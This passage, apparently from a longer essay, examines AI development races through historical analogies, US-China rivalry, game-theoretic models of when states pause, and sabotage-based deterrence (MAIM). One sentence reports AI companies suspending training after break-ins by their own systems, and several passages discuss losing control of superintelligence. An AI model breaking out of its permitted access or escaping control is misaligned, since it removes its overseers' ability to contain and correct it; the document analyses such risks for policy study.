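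Rotblat asked others why they stayed. He wrote that the most common reason was curiosity, as they wanted to see whether the bomb would work before arguing about its use. Some hoped it would save American lives by shortening the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was no longer competing to build a bomb, but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers.

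He was writing forty years later and as a critic, so the proportions may be off. It would also be unfair to call everyone who stayed a careerist, because the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, though a new one. Most of the refugees and British scientists had joined because of the German threat, and when it ended, they had another justification. Bunk's *How do you end up nervously joking about maybe ending the world?* puts more weight on inertia: after years of work under great pressure, people could not bring themselves to quit on the brink of success just because their original reason was gone.

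Scientists who objected but stayed on the project had little effect. In July 1945, seventy scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had heard the terms of surrender and refused them. The petition went through Groves and never reached Truman.

*Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* argues that continued secrecy after the war probably sped up the arms race, because advocates of an all-out hydrogen bomb programme could rely on inflated estimates of Soviet capabilities.

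### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it gives nobody the right to inspect laboratories. Around the same time, Soviet leaders approved a large expansion of their secret biological weapons programme.

Much of the pressure for the Soviet Union's biological weapons program came from scientists. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest scholarly history, assign a large role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences. He told military and party leaders that the new techniques of molecular biology would make much better weapons and that the country was falling behind the West.

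Ovchinnikov was right about Soviet biology, which had not recovered from the decades when the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's backing, drove genetics out of the universities. Biologists had trouble getting modern laboratories and foreign equipment for pure research, but they could get them for defence. Ovchinnikov may have believed what he told the generals, but a threat from abroad was also the best argument he had for funding his field.

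After signing the treaty, the government created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat and the military laboratories eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's second-in-command and emigrated to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues took it for granted that the Americans were cheating too.

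President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but Soviet officers wrongly thought his announcement was a trick. Alibek believed this until December 1991, when he toured the old American weapons sites and found them disused. American intelligence may have contributed to the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat, argued in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of continuing American work, presumably to make the Soviets waste money. If he was right, the deception helped to sustain a Soviet programme that endangered Americans.

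An accident at home did not stop the work either. In 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released a deadly agent into the air and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Leaders who wanted only to protect their own territory had good reason to reconsider, but the programme kept growing in the 1980s.

Much of this evidence comes from defectors and memoirs, and critics dispute some of Alibek's larger claims. But the broad outline is well established, because President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued in breach of the treaty.

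Nixon's decision supports the optimist's case, because his government closed a working biological weapons programme without waiting for its rival to do the same. But it gave up fairly little, since its nuclear arsenal already deterred an attack and its generals had never found biological weapons very useful. A leader who expects superhuman AI to settle the balance of power would give up far more by stopping.

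### Scientists who paused

Biologists in the open world behaved differently in the same years. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause until about 140 of them met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

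These scientists gave up work they wanted to do before it had hurt anybody, as engineers would have to do under a fail-safe on AI. But a laboratory that waited seven months lost very little, because its competitors were waiting too. Cheating would also have been nearly pointless, because academic biologists earn their reputations by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. The funder could withhold money, and no military backer was ready to replace it.

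The organisers of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended as guests while their government was building up Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme. The pause in research held among scientists who could see each other's work, but it had no effect on Biopreparat, which was adopting the same techniques.

AI company staff published an open letter in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, about the speed of work on the most advanced systems. They could do so because they worked for companies, whereas Szilard and the other Chicago scientists had to send their petition through a chain of command that could simply hold on to it. If a government took over the leading AI projects and classified them, employees would probably lose the freedom to publish such letters, which is one of the few ways a worried engineer can warn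 outsiders.

But publishing a letter does not stop the work. The biologists who called for the 1974 pause ran their own laboratories and could decide what happened in them. An AI engineer can resign or complain, but managers decide whether a training run continues, and their competitors have not promised to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic did suspend some of their training later that summer, but they did so in response to break-ins by their own systems.

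### Whether the United States and China are racing

Whether scientists stop therefore depends heavily on how much they fear a rival. Evidence of a race between the two countries is much easier to find in Washington than in Beijing.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes that this was the commission's top recommendation. The commission has no power to start such a programme, and the Genesis Mission that Trump launched a year later aims to speed up science. But officials still talk about a race. Jay Clayton's remark about the risk of not being first matters more than most, because his task force is supposed to assess the technology's dangers. Cybernews' *Trump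 announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* also reports that Trump said in late September that he did not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing AI.

The companies talk in similar terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples. In one, a submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that AI rules made by individual American states could weaken national security.

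Anthropic is evidence that conduct has changed as well as language. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the systems it was building, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a clear case of trading safety for speed out of fear of falling behind, although the competitor could just as well be American as Chinese.

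Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, who concludes that the picture of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not seem, at least in public, to be talking or acting as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They also compare technology companies that lobby on the issue to interest groups that exaggerated foreign dangers in the past, because the companies know more than the public about the supposed threat and profit from policies meant to answer it.

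China's record looks more like ambitious industrial policy than a crash programme. Abiri reports that Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to master advanced chips and basic software, and that in the same session he warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In its 2023 rules on generative AI, China dropped a plan to license every service in advance, apparently to help its companies, but kept security assessments and content controls. Abiri sees this as a narrower version of the American habit of giving up regulation to compete, but concedes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements.

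The lack of public signs that China is racing to superintelligence is good evidence about its declared policy and its companies, but much weaker evidence about a secret project. In the late 1970s, nobody could have learned from Soviet speeches that Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, existed. A large AI project would be harder to hide than a few laboratories, though, because it needs enormous quantities of chips and electricity.

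American export policy is a further reason to doubt that Washington is racing in earnest. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. It is odd to sell a rival equipment it could use to dominate the world, but officials might believe that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, or they might have given in to a profitable company. Also, in June 2026, the same government barred every foreign national from two of Anthropic's models.

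Both camps claim more than the evidence supports. American officials and companies often act as if they are in a race, though not consistently, and there is little evidence that China is in the same race. This is less reassuring for a fail-safe than it sounds, because Los Alamos and Biopreparat both pressed on even though their rivals had dropped out. China's leaders may also start to race if they hear often enough that America already is.

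### Whether a lead buys safety

Some Americans favour racing even though they accept that it is dangerous, because they think the winner can then be careful. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the general idea of dropping safety rules now to get ahead and fixing the problems later. He argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow companies down enough to matter, and the security a state gains by being first exceeds the danger it creates by hurrying.

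Abiri is most persuasive on how quickly leads disappear. In January 2024, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on a popular public ranking based on users' votes. By February 2025, the lead was 1.7%, even though American companies had about ten times as much computing capacity as Chinese ones and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, published research, leaks and engineers moving between employers. The figures are now old, and they may exaggerate how close the two sides were, because two models can please users equally well in conversation while one is much better at difficult research.

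His argument that rules impose little burden is weaker. It relies partly on studies of environmental regulation, which generally find small effects on competitiveness. A duty to disclose test results may well have a similarly small effect, but a halt of several months would not.

On the third condition, Abiri argues that a leading state harms itself by rushing. Weakly guarded models help foreign hackers and propagandists now, could later help small groups make biological weapons, and might eventually leave governments with an AGI they cannot control. If a rival develops the same capability a few months later, the leading state has taken all these risks for a brief advantage. When both states make this choice, each makes the other less safe, which is what the title of his article refers to.

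In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete fiercely, in part because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that a country two years ahead could spend some of that time making its systems safe, while one two months ahead could not. The United States could then use its strength to press other states to accept an international safety regime.

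If AI progress stays gradual, Abiri's evidence suggests that rivals will keep catching up. If AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough to leave a rival far behind, as Aschenbrenner expects. But each month would then be most valuable, so the leader would be most tempted not to spend it on safety.

Rendall and colleagues also question Aschenbrenner's apparent assumptions that China would not attack before America reached superintelligence, and that Washington could afterwards intimidate or disarm China with tolerable losses. They doubt his assumption that the winner would care about safety, because they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence might help an American dictator. AI Frontiers similarly argues that whoever controlled such a system could ignore Congress and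 the courts.

The United States once had the kind of lead Aschenbrenner had in mind. By the end of 1944, it was years ahead of Germany in developing an atomic bomb and had evidence of this. It could have slowed down, measured how readily nitrogen fuses before the first test, or let its scientists debate what the weapon was for. Instead, it tested the bomb as early as it could, because by then its leaders were trying to defeat Japan and were also thinking about the Soviet Union.

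Anthropic's revised policy has a related weakness. A company that will pause only when it is well ahead has to be sure of its lead, and its competitors have strong reasons to hide their progress. If all of them adopt the same rule and none is well ahead, none will pause.

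## When stopping is in a state's interest

A government considering whether to halt a dangerous AI project has to guess what its rival will do. Halting may give the rival the lead if it keeps racing, but both may be better off if the rival halts too. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each side's result depends on what the other does, to work out when a state would gain by pausing. They disagree mainly about which of two games the United States and China are playing.

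### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose that two states, A and B, each choose once between pausing and racing. Each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and A's ranking comes first in each pair. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 2, although each could have had 3 if both had paused. A promise to pause is worth very little here, because each state would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word.

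In a trust game, each state's two best outcomes change places:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the trust game, each state would rather both paused than race alone, perhaps because racing alone could end in catastrophe. State A pauses if it expects B to pause and races if it expects B to race, though it would prefer that both pause. Both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists also call this game the stag hunt or the trust dilemma.

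States in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties heavy enough to make them prefer stopping, while states in a trust game already prefer to stop if the other side does and need good reason to believe that it will.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects any treaty to be very unstable, because governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also understand what they could win. A philosophy teacher disagrees in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026). If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes, and the payoff is zero. A state that builds it alone loses control with probability q and otherwise wins. If disaster is k times as bad as victory is good, building alone is worse than a shared halt whenever q is greater than 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% if disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

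The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because a state that expects its rival to halt has no reason to fear losing. That fear can make states race when they distrust each other, but in this calculation only the attraction of winning can turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on k, and leaders may not choose the value a philosopher would. A reader commenting on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* pointed out that someone who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning the race as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. They could then accept a substantial risk to everyone else.

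### How much caution to give up

Governments and companies can also keep building but take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this choice. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's system works equals the team's safety level, and if the system fails, it causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

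If μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners, but if μ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

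| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger, because each has less chance of winning if it plays safe. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

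When every team can see the others' capability, the leader's safety level is its margin over the runner-up divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the leader's safety level is only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If it were more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. Two teams that discover they are nearly level therefore take almost no precautions.

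Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI developers knew little about their own capability when the paper appeared, because they knew what money and staff they had but not how hard the problem was. The protection this ignorance provides disappears as the route to superintelligence becomes clearer.

Reducing enmity lowers the risk. With two teams and μ = 2, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 42% to 23% when all capabilities are public, and from 33% to 19% when they are private.

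In this model the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. A weaker state may well win when m is low, but even the smallest lead settles the race when m is very high. The paper finds that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless a lead is highly decisive. In its main example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once m passes 6.

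Openness may show two states that they are far apart, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they compete harder. If m is low, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so the calming effect is stronger. So Sarah Kreps's hope that openness would calm a race is more reasonable while the route to AGI is uncertain than near the end of a close race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War races. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind, sped up its own programme and put a satellite in orbit four months later. In the missile race, Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they did not have. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

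The examples show rivals reacting to what they believe about each other. They are weaker evidence for the model, because the disaster in the model is an accident with a new technology, while the main danger of the missile race was war.

### A model in which states can pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. The paper is a preprint and has not had peer review. Its model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each of them either pauses or races. Five numbers describe their situation:

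- Δ (delta) is the capability gap, or how far the frontrunner is ahead.
- W is the winner's advantage. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control. A catastrophe is worth −C to both states, whoever causes it.
- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.
- s is the safety level. A state that pauses has s = 1, and Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races has s = 0.85. The winner of the race therefore causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it raced, and never if it paused.

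If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P_win = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. It loses with probability P_lose = 1 − P_win. A state that races against a pausing rival also gains speed. The model measures this boost by B = (1 − s)/σ, which has the same effect as adding 0.15 to the racer's capability. A laggard can therefore cancel a lead of 0.15 by cutting corners while the frontrunner pauses.

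Each state has two thresholds. The frontrunner pauses if it expects the laggard to pause when

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1.

This is its cooperation threshold. It pauses even if it expects the laggard to race when

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × P_lose − 1,

which is its unilateral threshold. The laggard's thresholds are the same, with P_win in place of P_lose. Both formulas rise with a state's chance of losing a fair contest, because a state that will probably lose has more to gain from a sprint.

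Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, so that for each state a catastrophe is twice as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it. B is then 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. If the states are level (Δ = 0), each has a 50% chance of winning. The cooperation threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.59, and the unilateral threshold is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.86. C lies between the two, so each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race.

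The same calculation for wider gaps gives the following results.

| | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner's cooperation threshold | 1.59 | 0.39 | −0.75 |
| Frontrunner's unilateral threshold | 8.86 | 4.31 | −0.06 |
| Laggard's cooperation threshold | 1.59 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Laggard's unilateral threshold | 8.86 | 13.42 | 17.79 |
| Outcome when C = 2 | Both pause or both race | Both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |

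At Δ = 0.1 the frontrunner would join a shared pause. The laggard would not, because it would win only 27% of the time if both paused, but 62% if it raced alone. The frontrunner can predict this, so it races too. At Δ = 0.3 the frontrunner is far enough ahead to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard still races in the hope of a lucky win.

At Δ = 0, a state does better by pausing only if it is at least 79% sure its rival will pause too. Each state gets 0.50 if both pause and about 0.13 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0.45 and the other gets −0.06. If C were 4, a state would need to be only about 31% sure. If C were 1, racing alone would be worth 0.57, more than a shared pause, and the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

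### Advice to keep the lead

In this model, whether Aschenbrenner's advice to keep a lead and spend it on safety is sound depends on the size of the lead.

With C = 2, a shared pause stops being stable once the gap Δ passes about 0.03. Between about 0.03 and 0.17, both states race, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. Above about 0.17, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. At Δ = 0.3, the laggard wins about 18% of the time and 15% of its wins end in catastrophe, so the overall risk is about 2.7%.

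A small lead may therefore be worse than none, even for the state that holds it. With a lead of Δ = 0.1, the frontrunner's expected payoff is 0.32. With no lead, it would get 0.50 if both states paused, but only 0.13 if they failed to trust each other and raced. A large lead is worth having, since the payoff rises to 0.76 at Δ = 0.3. But a state that starts from equality must race to build one, and must pass through the range in which both sides race. The model cannot represent racing first and pausing later.

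A government also could not find its own position in the table, because Δ has no measurable unit and the earlier evidence on American and Chinese models does not show whether the real gap is closer to 0.1 or 0.3. A leader who overestimates the gap might pause with too small a lead and be overtaken, while one who underestimates it might race unnecessarily.

Whether stopping is in a state's interest also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which describes another model of risky technology races, concludes that when hostility is only moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the same research as finding that a wider gap between the two lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. A leader that tries to extend its lead by threatening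 or humiliating its rival may therefore not gain the safety it hoped for.

Changing the other parameters can do more to encourage a pause than widening the gap. If the loser could expect to keep 30% of the value of a win, W would fall from 1 to 0.7. At Δ = 0.1, the laggard's cooperation threshold would then drop from 2.79 to 1.65, and with C = 2 the states would be back in a trust game. *The IAEA Solution* describes a roughly similar bargain, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

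Greater uncertainty also favors a pause. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while Δ stays at 0.1, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best reply is to pause as well. (σ is the inverse of m, the decisiveness of a lead, so m falls from 10 to 5.) States therefore have the best chance of a stable pause while nobody is sure how to build superintelligence, which is also when the danger is hardest to see.

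### Assumptions that change the answer

These results depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They also note that the typical forecast for extinction itself is around 5%. With a 5% risk, the cooperation threshold at Δ = 0 rises from 1.59 to 2.93, so at C = 2 two equal states would race instead of having a chance to trust each other. With a 30% risk, the threshold falls to 0.58.

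In each of these cases, the amount of safety a state gives up determines how much speed it gains. But some real precautions may slow a project greatly and add little safety, while others may add a lot of safety with little delay.

Pausing is also much more favorable to a state in the model than it would be in reality. In the model, a state that pauses still competes, and if it wins, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. Those assumptions may fit a short delay to finish safety work that engineers already understand, but not a moratorium that might last for decades because nobody knows how to control the system.

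Suppose instead that a shared pause means nobody builds superintelligence, that each state values this outcome halfway between a safe win and a safe loss, and that a state racing alone is certain to succeed. A pause is then worth 0.5 and racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so the cooperation threshold is 2.33 for both states, whatever the gap between them. Equal states would find it harder to agree than in the original model, where the threshold is 1.59. But at Δ = 0.1 the laggard would find it easier, because it would no longer expect the pause to end in its rival's victory. A state that is behind may therefore have good reason to accept a real halt even if it would reject a careful race.

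Another assumption is that both states know C and agree on it. At Δ = 0.1, a frontrunner that put C at 4 would still race if the laggard put C at 2, because it would know that the laggard was going to race. If China is the laggard, convincing Washington of the danger would therefore achieve little while Beijing remained unconvinced. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, but a president facing an election and a scientist protecting a career may each have reasons to race that are unrelated to the national interest.

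Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimate of C is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that concern spread quickly in those years. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and polls of the public are weak evidence of how a handful of leaders would weigh catastrophe against supremacy.

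A game with one move also ends when somebody wins, so only the winner's safety matters in this model. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are more dangerous when the loser's work could also cause a disaster, because each state bears all the disadvantages of its own caution while part of the benefit depends on its rival. But the states in their model cannot choose to stop. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* allows states to stop, and its underlying calculation suggests that the possibility of a loser's system also escaping may make pausing the only stable outcome when the risk is high. The added danger from a loser that carries on could therefore make both states keener to avoid a race.

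### When one state pauses alone

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a simpler model of two equal states. Each state either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates, putting less effort into reducing risk. The state that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both also lose c. If only one accelerates, the other gets there first with probability x, which is less than half.

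A state that accelerates against a careful rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, they are in a trust game. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, accelerating raises a state's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. The state accelerates if c is 1, but if c is 3 it would rather both kept to the baseline.

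Roussel and colleagues conclude that cooperation is stable if a catastrophe would be harmful enough. Abraham and colleagues reach the same conclusion and, despite the title of their report, do not claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma.

The two models differ on what a state should do if its rival refuses to cooperate. In the RAND model, it should always accelerate, however large c is, because both states bear c in full once either accelerates, and accelerating improves its own chance of coming first. In the preprint's model, only the winner's safety matters, so a careful frontrunner that is likely to win makes the world safer by pausing alone. The RAND assumption fits dangers that a reckless project creates for everyone even if it loses, such as leaked models or a military crisis. The preprint's assumption fits a danger that comes only from the first superintelligence. If both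 kinds of danger are real, pausing alone does some good, but less than the results for Δ = 0.3 suggest.

Abraham and colleagues also let the states choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not arrive, and the states then collect the ordinary profits of AI. The example above with c = 1 was a prisoner's dilemma when played once. If it is repeated and each state keeps to one pace throughout, cooperation can hold, but careful development has to earn more per round than accelerated development. The required difference is 0.11 if p is 0.9 and 1 if p is 0.5.

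Cooperation is therefore easier while AGI still seems far off, because ordinary profits then matter more than the final prize. But this holds only if careful development earns more in the meantime than faster development. AI companies and their governments seem to believe that faster development brings in more money and influence at every step. If they are right, repeating the game makes the problem worse, and only a larger c can offset it.

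States that remember each other's past choices can also each keep to the baseline as long as the other does, and threaten to accelerate permanently after any breach. The threat works if the states value the future enough and can detect a breach. It loses its force near the end of the race, when a state that breaks the agreement may win before its rival can respond. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a different set of games to include risks that accumulate along the way, and concludes that such risks could create conditions for cooperation.

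### The case that a race defeats its own purpose

The models do not specify how large the danger is. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who wants to race has already accepted that it is very large. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else follows.

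The race rests on the assumption that superintelligence could overpower every army on earth. If that is true, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it as well as everyone else. Losing control would also be more likely, because a system would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage before rivals caught up or intervened, leaving little time to develop methods of control.

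A rival that expected to be at America's mercy would also have a strong motive to attack first. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons it might not, and each has a problem. A rival that didn't understand what was coming would not be racing. America would find it hard to keep a project of that size secret. And if the rival thought it could still win, the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Like Rendall and colleagues, they also warn that even a well-controlled system could end American democracy.

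They conclude that informed governments are in a trust game, because each would prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. They illustrate the difficulty with a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. But if an agreement could bring the chance of Chinese development below 10%, the same government would hold back, even without being certain that China would do the same.

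How certain a state needs to be that its rival will cooperate depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which each state gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it defects alone, 1 if both defect and 0 if it cooperates alone. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it is more than about 11% sure that its rival will, compared with 79% in the earlier worked example. They are right in principle that imperfect verification can be enough, but the amount of imperfection states could tolerate ranges from very large to fairly small.

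Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on the assumption that governments seek survival and treat subjection to a rival as no better than extinction. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, that means C = 0 when W = 1, and two equal states would race. Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite result because they assume that states see little value in winning for its own sake. If its rival has stopped, a state that cares only about survival gains nothing by building a dangerous machine.

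A state that wants dominance, however, sees a rival's pause as an opportunity. Some supporters of an American project seem to want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who hoped in 2024 that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Even a government that wanted only security might decide that it needed supremacy to be permanently safe, because a paused rival could start again at any time.

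The argument is therefore strongest against people who say they would race only out of fear. They ought to prefer a halt that both sides keep, and have good reason to help make one possible. Against a leader who wants to rule, the argument depends on the risk of losing control of the AI or provoking a war. Neither game in the tables includes an attack on a rival's project, although a state that is behind may consider one if it can neither win the race nor trust a pause.

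## Halting a rival by threat of sabotage

A government that can neither win a race nor trust its rival to pause might try to wreck the rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that great powers would threaten each other with such sabotage, and argued that the threat could hold all of them back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could have attacked the other without being destroyed itself.

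### Why states might sabotage each other

Suppose Chinese intelligence reports that an American laboratory is close to superintelligence. The Americans may be able to use the system to dominate China, or they may lose control of it, which could endanger everyone, including China. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China's leaders would see a threat to their survival either way, and would disable the project rather than wait to find out. American leaders would reason the same way about a Chinese project.

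The project would also be fairly easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the most advanced work needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the best chips come through supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

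Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to escalate in steps, each of which gives the rival another chance to back down. States would start with espionage, to learn what the rival is doing, and then use covert sabotage to slow or spoil the work. If that failed, they might turn to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary. The most serious step would be to threaten things unrelated to AI.

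The proposals for keeping this standoff stable borrow heavily from the Cold War. Rivals should tell each other the steps by which a conflict would escalate, so that neither mistakes a minor act of sabotage for the start of a war. They should build their largest data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They should distinguish projects that threaten the balance of power from ordinary commercial AI, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They should also avoid protecting their own projects so well that a rival panics, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit the missile defences that had worried each of them.

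MAIM is partly a prediction and partly advice, and a reader can accept one without the other. For example, sabotage could be likely and still be a terrible thing to plan on. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the two. The prediction is that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because China would sabotage the project to avoid losing nearly all its power, and the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The advice is that the two countries should improve their systems slowly and together while the threat of sabotage remains.

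### Four conditions for deterrence

To deter a rival is to make an action look so costly, or so likely to fail, that the rival does not attempt it. A threat to sabotage an AI project would need:

1. a red line that both sides can recognise, and that the rival has to cross to reach superintelligence
2. detection early enough for a response
3. a threat that the rival believes
4. damage that lasts long enough to matter.

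In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tested the proposal against a similar but longer list of conditions. MIRI, which published the paper, favours an international halt to advanced AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compared the proposal with nuclear deterrence, which meets the conditions unusually well.

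| What deterrence needs | Nuclear attack | A rival's AI project |
|---|---|---|
| A plain red line | A launch | Gradual progress with no single forbidden act |
| Detection in time | Satellites and radar can see missiles in flight | Spies have to judge progress inside a foreign laboratory |
| A believable threat | Enough weapons survive to strike back | The state making the threat has to attack first and risk retaliation |
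| Lasting damage | Whole cities destroyed | Data centres that the owner can rebuild |

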